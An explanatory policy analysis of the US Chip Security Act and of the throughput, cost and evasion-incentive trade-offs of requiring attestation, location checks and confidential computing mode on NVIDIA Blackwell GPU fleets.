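Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. News reports differ on what it would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which follows a House committee's press release, describes mandatory location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과*, which is based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a light rule that does not require location tracking or remote shutdown and lets the Commerce Department waive parts of it.

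The committee's text supports the lighter reading. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and which includes periodic audits at the buyer's site. Commerce would choose among these options and have up to a year from the law's enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips, using techniques that were already feasible and appropriate on the day of enactment. An in-person audit takes no computing time, so a company might comply with no performance overhead. Rehman, who stresses that she is not a lawyer, objects that owners could hide chips before a scheduled visit and that inspections should be random. Timed replies from the chips would be one way to cover the time between visits.

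The act had not become law in early December 2026. Negotiators were considering including it and other export measures in the annual defence bill and were circulating revised wording, so the final text may differ from the March version. Interest rose after reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based NVIDIA customer, had helped supply restricted chips to China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with its chips into China and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocate of AI safety rules estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that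 at least a couple of the measures would pass.

### Cheap checks and distrustful buyers

Proponents can point out that Blackwell GPUs can already sign reports about themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that accurate location reports could save owners work by showing that they had not diverted their chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could build the tracking the act calls for. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed his interview with MIT Technology Review, notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to questions. His account is consistent with what the company did two weeks later.

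This case is strong for identity checks, fairly strong for location, and weaker for the other features. Chips don't yet have a meter that resists tampering by their owner, and signed training records need inspectors as well as firmware. CNAS (2024) itself asked for public research money and easier export terms for chips with such features, which suggests that its researchers did not expect companies to develop them unaided.

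Critics have better arguments about risk than about speed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. For location checks that time a chip's reply, only "untested" still seems right, because their accuracy under attack hasn't been tested. NVIDIA's objection to kill switches is more serious. Anyone who stole a regulator's licensing key, or found a flaw in the firmware that checks it, might be able to disable chips in hospitals and banks. That objection applies to licences and off-switches but has little force against a read-only location check, which can't stop a chip. Software experts told Reuters that NVIDIA could verify locations without making its products less secure.

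Making the features harder to defeat would also make mistakes more expensive. The flexHEG memo calls for a device that tampering would permanently disable, so a false alarm during a repair could destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

Benchmarks also don't measure distrust among buyers. After American politicians called for location checks, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA to ask whether its chips contained backdoors, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Publishing the agent's source code lets customers see what it collects, but they still can't inspect the firmware that signs the reports. CSIS's *Trusted Chips* says that "trusted" chips still lack a clear definition and warns that the discussion could distract from policy problems. A foreign buyer and an American regulator might mean opposite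 things by a trusted chip. Losing a customer over that disagreement would hurt a seller far more than the computing work of signing a report every few minutes.

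## The cost of leaving these features on across a fleet

Signing a report takes little work on one chip, but a rule would cover whole fleets, and some versions of it could also require confidential mode. If a fleet of N chips loses a share L of its throughput, restoring the original output takes this many extra chips:

N × L / (1 − L)

A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would need about 3,100 more to make up for a 3 percent performance loss, about 13,600 more for a 12 percent loss, and about 42,900 more for a 30 percent loss.

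### What a GPU costs in 2026

Published prices for Blackwell GPUs vary by a factor of more than three, mostly because they measure different things. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) collects cloud companies' posted prices. In November 2026 the median hourly price without a commitment was $7.99 for a B200 and $9.32 for a B300, and the median for a reserved B300 was $5.02. The index leaves out negotiated contracts, which large customers usually have.

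Customers were paying less in the spring. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* reports April transaction prices of about $3.82 an hour for a B200 and $4.03 for a B300. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, whose index weights large clouds more heavily, shows $3.68 for the B200.

Owners pay even less per GPU-hour. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an investors' analysis, draws on recent purchase orders for racks of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Each rack cost just under $5.0 million, or about $5.7 million with networking and installation, which is $79,000 per GPU. Spread over five years, with space and power included, each GPU costs about $2.30 for every hour of the year. Epoch AI, a research institute, models a one-gigawatt data centre filled with the earlier GB200 racks at $8.5 million per megawatt a year. If those racks also draw about 132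 kilowatts, a GPU costs roughly $1.80 an hour. That falls to $1.50 if the servers last seven years and rises to $2.70 if they last three.

The table uses $4 an hour, close to the April transactions. The range runs from Data Gravity's $2.30 to the $9.32 list price.

| Throughput loss | Extra GPUs | Rent per year at $4 an hour | Range | Price to buy and install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,100 | $108 million | $62–253 million | $0.24 billion |
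| 12% | 13,600 | $478 million | $275 million–1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 30% | 42,900 | $1.5 billion | $0.9–3.5 billion | $3.4 billion |

The original 100,000 GPUs would rent for $3.5 billion a year on the same assumption, and would take $7.9 billion to buy and install.

The purchase prices exclude data center construction, so they apply only to an owner with spare space. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Bernstein's analysts put the physical infrastructure for one GB200 rack at $2.5 million, which adds about $35,000 per GPU. Epoch AI separately estimates $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except the computing hardware, or about $26,000 per GPU.

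Some owners can't expand because their site has no more electricity, so they lose output instead. At Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site, a 12 percent loss would waste about $1 billion of the $8.5 billion annual cost.

### Attestation, inference and training

The size of the bill depends mainly on what the rule requires and what the chips are doing.

| Case for 100,000 GPUs | Main assumption | Extra GPUs | Rent per year | Range of extra GPUs |
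|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation alone | Each GPU stops for 10 seconds every hour | 280 | $10 million | 0 to 3,400 |
| Confidential mode, adapted inference | 3% loss | 3,100 | $108 million | 1,000 to 16,800 |
| Confidential mode, training | 12% loss | 13,600 | $478 million | 11,100 to 68,000 |

The ten-second stop is a high guess, since the GPU may not stop at all. With NVIDIA's default of one check a day, stops of that length would take up the capacity of 12 GPUs. A check every five minutes would take up the capacity of 3,400, or about 390 if each stop lasted the 1.16 seconds measured for a CPU and an H200. These figures cover attestation alone and assume that GPUs working on the same job all check at the same moment.

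Extrapolating from one machine to a fleet is fairly safe here because the checks don't depend on one another. The verifier also needs little compute. If 100,000 GPUs each sent a report every five minutes, about 333 reports would arrive per second. At 1.16 seconds of processing per report, they would occupy about 390 CPU cores.

False alarms could take more GPU time than the checks themselves. At that frequency the fleet would run 28.8 million checks a day. If one in a million failed by mistake, and each failure idled an eight-GPU server for a day while somebody investigated, about 230 GPUs would be out of service at any given time. The one-in-a-million rate is an assumption, and nobody has published a measured one.

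**Confidential mode on adapted inference.** The 3 percent loss comes from large models that return long answers. The range runs from 1 percent to the 14.4 percent that Asad and Grunseid measured with 256-token answers. Extrapolating from one server to 12,500 is reasonable if each server holds a complete copy of the model and serves its own customers, but not if the service processes prompts on one server and generates answers on another.

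An operator also has to plan for busy periods. The Mozilla engineers warn in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* that a fleet sized from measurements at low load may be too small. They suggest a reserve of 15 to 25 percent, which would add 15,000 to 25,000 GPUs to a fleet of 100,000, though their figure applies to single H100s.

The measured losses from training in confidential mode range from 10 to 32 percent. They all come from one server with eight GPUs, so applying them to a cluster is an extrapolation. The 12 percent figure is for a dense model on B200s. Including the earlier estimate for gradients that travel between servers through the CPUs raises the loss to 15 to 18 percent for that model, or 17,000 to 23,000 extra GPUs, and to 27 to 40 percent for the mixture-of-experts model, or 37,000 to 68,000 extra GPUs.

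These numbers may be too low, because doubling the chips in a training run does not quite double its speed. A developer might let the run take longer instead of adding chips. A 90-day run would take 102 days at a 12 percent loss of throughput and 123 to 150 days at a 27 to 40 percent loss. For a company racing to release a model, that delay could matter more than the cost of renting more chips.

### What the operator would have paid anyway

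A rule requiring confidential mode would impose these performance losses only on operators who would otherwise leave it off. For operators who already use it, the rule would add only the overhead of the extra checks.

The best-known example is Apple's June 2026 expansion of Private Cloud Compute, which runs requests too demanding for Apple's devices and had previously used only Apple's own chips and data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, new parts of the system run in Google Cloud on NVIDIA GPUs with Confidential Computing, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, state that the GPUs are Blackwells, and NVIDIA wrote that its GPUs "are now used" for this inference.

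The three accounts are consistent, but each comes from a company with a stake in the service, and none includes the number of GPUs or the throughput loss. Apple also wrote that it would phase in the system's full set of protections over a summer preview, so the June announcements don't show that every protection was working from the start.

If a regulator asked for an hourly attestation report from those servers, the only added overhead would be attestation itself, and perhaps less than that, because the machines already produce such reports for Apple's devices. Apple also keeps other records a regulator might want, including an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors. These records are meant to protect users' privacy and don't measure how much computing the chips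 have done.

Large fleets are likely to include some GPUs that already run in confidential mode. If that share is f, a rule requiring the mode everywhere adds (1 − f) times the number of extra GPUs needed to offset the performance loss across the whole fleet. If half of a training fleet is already confidential and the loss is 12 percent, the rule would account for 6,800 of the 13,600 extra GPUs.

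That share may grow for reasons unrelated to governance. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers "Confidential Bare Metal" to frontier model builders who want to protect their models on other companies' infrastructure. A sales pitch is weak evidence of adoption, but developers have their own reason to want their weights encrypted.

NVIDIA's daily identity check works with confidential mode off, so it would be wrong to attribute the 12 or 30 percent performance losses in the training benchmarks to a location rule.

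### Costs outside throughput

Adapting an inference engine takes engineers' time, and Verma and Drean note that having to do this departs from NVIDIA's promise that customers can "lift and shift" their software into confidential mode. The changes can be short, but Asad and Grunseid observe that the performance loss depends as much on the engine version as on the hardware, so the team has to retest after each upgrade.

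A large operator can easily afford this work. Reducing the loss from 30 to 3 percent on 100,000 GPUs frees about 39,800 of them, worth $1.4 billion a year in rent. On a single eight-GPU server, the same improvement is worth about $110,000 a year, which might not pay for one engineer. Small operators will mostly have to wait until the standard versions of vLLM and SGLang include the changes. According to Asad and Grunseid, developers were still working on them in June 2026.

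Developers also lose detailed GPU profiling, which confidential mode blocks. Asad and Grunseid advise operators to rely on CPU profiles from inside the virtual machine, timing markers in their own code and total throughput. An operator could set aside some ordinary servers for profiling, but a problem that occurs only in confidential mode would not show up there. Nobody has estimated the cost of the extra debugging time.

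Blocking direct networking slows work and leaves network equipment underused. Data Gravity estimates the cost of one rack's network connections at several hundred thousand dollars, and servers that pass all their traffic through the CPUs would have difficulty using those connections at full speed.

Starting and recovering servers takes up less of the fleet's capacity. If every server restarted once a day, loading would use the equivalent of 360 GPUs across the fleet with the slowest loader and about 23 with the fastest, though an ordinary restart would take some of that time too. After a restart, the server may also have to bring users' cached conversations back from CPU memory, which more than doubled the time to first token in one of Yin and Wang's tests.

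Power draw per GPU did not rise in the tests. The driver reserves 700 megabytes of memory on each B200, but this matters little. Across 100,000 GPUs it adds up to 70 terabytes, or the usable memory of about 380 of them.

The fleet's power bill can still rise because the extra GPUs need electricity. At about 1.9 kilowatts of rack power each, 3,100 extra GPUs would need about 6 megawatts and 42,900 would need about 80 megawatts.

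### Whether a single-digit loss is too small to matter

Operators already face much larger swings in price. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reports that B200 rent on one marketplace index rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour over six weeks in the spring. A 3 percent loss would have added between 7 and 15 cents to those prices. Sarı found H200s listed at $2.09 to $13.78 an hour in the same week, though with different configurations.

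Idle time also affects cost more than a 3 percent loss of throughput does. In Data Gravity's model, an hour of useful work costs $2.88 if the rack is busy 80 percent of the time and $3.84 if it is busy 60 percent of the time. Losing 3 percent of throughput has about the same effect as a drop in utilization from 80 to 77.6 percent. A loss of this size seems very unlikely to put anyone out of business or make confidential inference impractical.

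That shows operators can afford the loss, but a governance feature also needs them to accept it. An operator can't do much about the market price of GPUs, but it can change a setting that frees 3,100 of them. The saving, $108 million a year, would pay for a good-sized team to find a way around the rule. Customers who want privacy will pay for confidential mode because they benefit from it. The benefits of a location or training rule go mostly to other people, so the operator has no such reason to accept even a small loss.

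The argument also applies only to inference on a modified engine with infrequent checks. On the current figures, it does not extend to training.

### Uneven losses and the motive to switch off

Suppose three companies each run 1,000 GPUs in confidential mode. The first serves a large model on an adapted engine and loses 3 percent of its throughput, equivalent to 31 GPUs or $1.1 million a year. The second serves small models on an unmodified engine, and the third fine-tunes models with LoRA. These two each lose about 30 percent, so switching confidential mode off would gain each of them the equivalent of about 430 GPUs, worth $15 million a year.

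Adding servers restores total throughput but doesn't shorten each user's wait, which is a further problem for services that need fast replies. Turning these features on more than doubled the interval between tokens when a single user ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with an unmodified engine. A second server would add capacity for another user but wouldn't reduce that interval.

Training seems to lose more performance than adapted inference, which is unfortunate for governance because proposals such as Shavit's are designed to monitor large training runs. The operators whose compliance matters most would therefore have the strongest motive to evade monitoring.

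A GPU's attestation report shows whether the mode is on, but an owner could easily evade a daily check at a predictable time by switching the mode on for the check and off again afterwards. With the slowest model loader, the two restarts would take about ten minutes plus boot time, or around 1 percent of the day, and the owner would get 14 to 43 percent more throughput for the rest of it. Checks at random times that require a response faster than a server can restart would be harder to evade.

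A rule could also avoid the problem by not requiring confidential mode. Hourly attestation with a ten-second stop slows every workload by at most about 0.3 percent if all the chips in a job check at the same time, so a company that trains models would gain hardly more from evading the rule than one that serves them. Uneven losses are therefore a strong objection to requiring confidential mode but a weak one to requiring identity or location checks.

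### What software can fix and what needs new silicon

According to Data Gravity, the large cloud companies depreciate AI servers over four to six years, so many of the Blackwell chips installed in 2026 could still be running in 2030. An improvement delivered in software would reach the fleet well before one that needs a new chip.

| Source of the loss | Software on installed chips | New hardware |
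|---|---|---|
| Scheduler waits for token readback | A worker thread removes most of it | Not needed |
| Slow kernel launches | Larger graphs remove much of it in inference; untested in training | Perhaps, if NVIDIA's firmware can't shorten the setup |
| Slow copies between CPU and GPU | Several contexts restore 60 to 70% of normal speed; TEE-I/O could do better on Blackwell with a suitable CPU | Needed for TEE-I/O on Hopper |
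| No direct access for network cards | No remedy yet | GPUs and network cards that both support TDISP |
| Lower NVLink bandwidth on Blackwell | Splitting a model across fewer GPUs reduces the traffic | Faster encryption in the links |
| No arithmetic in Blackwell's switches | New kernels do the sums on the GPUs | Switches that can safely handle plaintext |

Software improvements help most in inference. Cutting the performance loss from 30 percent to 3 percent removes about 93 percent of the extra GPUs needed to offset it, without replacing any chips, and a future NVIDIA driver may provide part of that improvement for operators.

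For training, it is still disputed how much of the loss comes from software and how much from silicon, since the H200 results cast doubt on Asad and Grunseid's view that software can't recover any of it. On a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, reducing the loss from 12 percent to 11 percent would free about 1,300 GPUs, worth $45 million a year.

Replacing chips just to remove the loss would make no sense for adapted inference. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gives prices of up to $8.8 million for a rack of Rubin GPUs, NVIDIA's next generation, or about $122,000 per GPU. Buying 3,100 more Blackwell GPUs to make up for the loss would cost about $240 million, while replacing all 100,000 with Rubin GPUs would cost about $12 billion. Owners will buy Rubin because it is faster, and they will get any improvement in confidential mode with it.

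A regulator who wants more than identity and location checks may have to wait for the same replacement cycle. Software can request more frequent reports from a Blackwell GPU, but a meter that the owner can't alter, or permission checks spread through the chip, would probably have to be designed into the chip.
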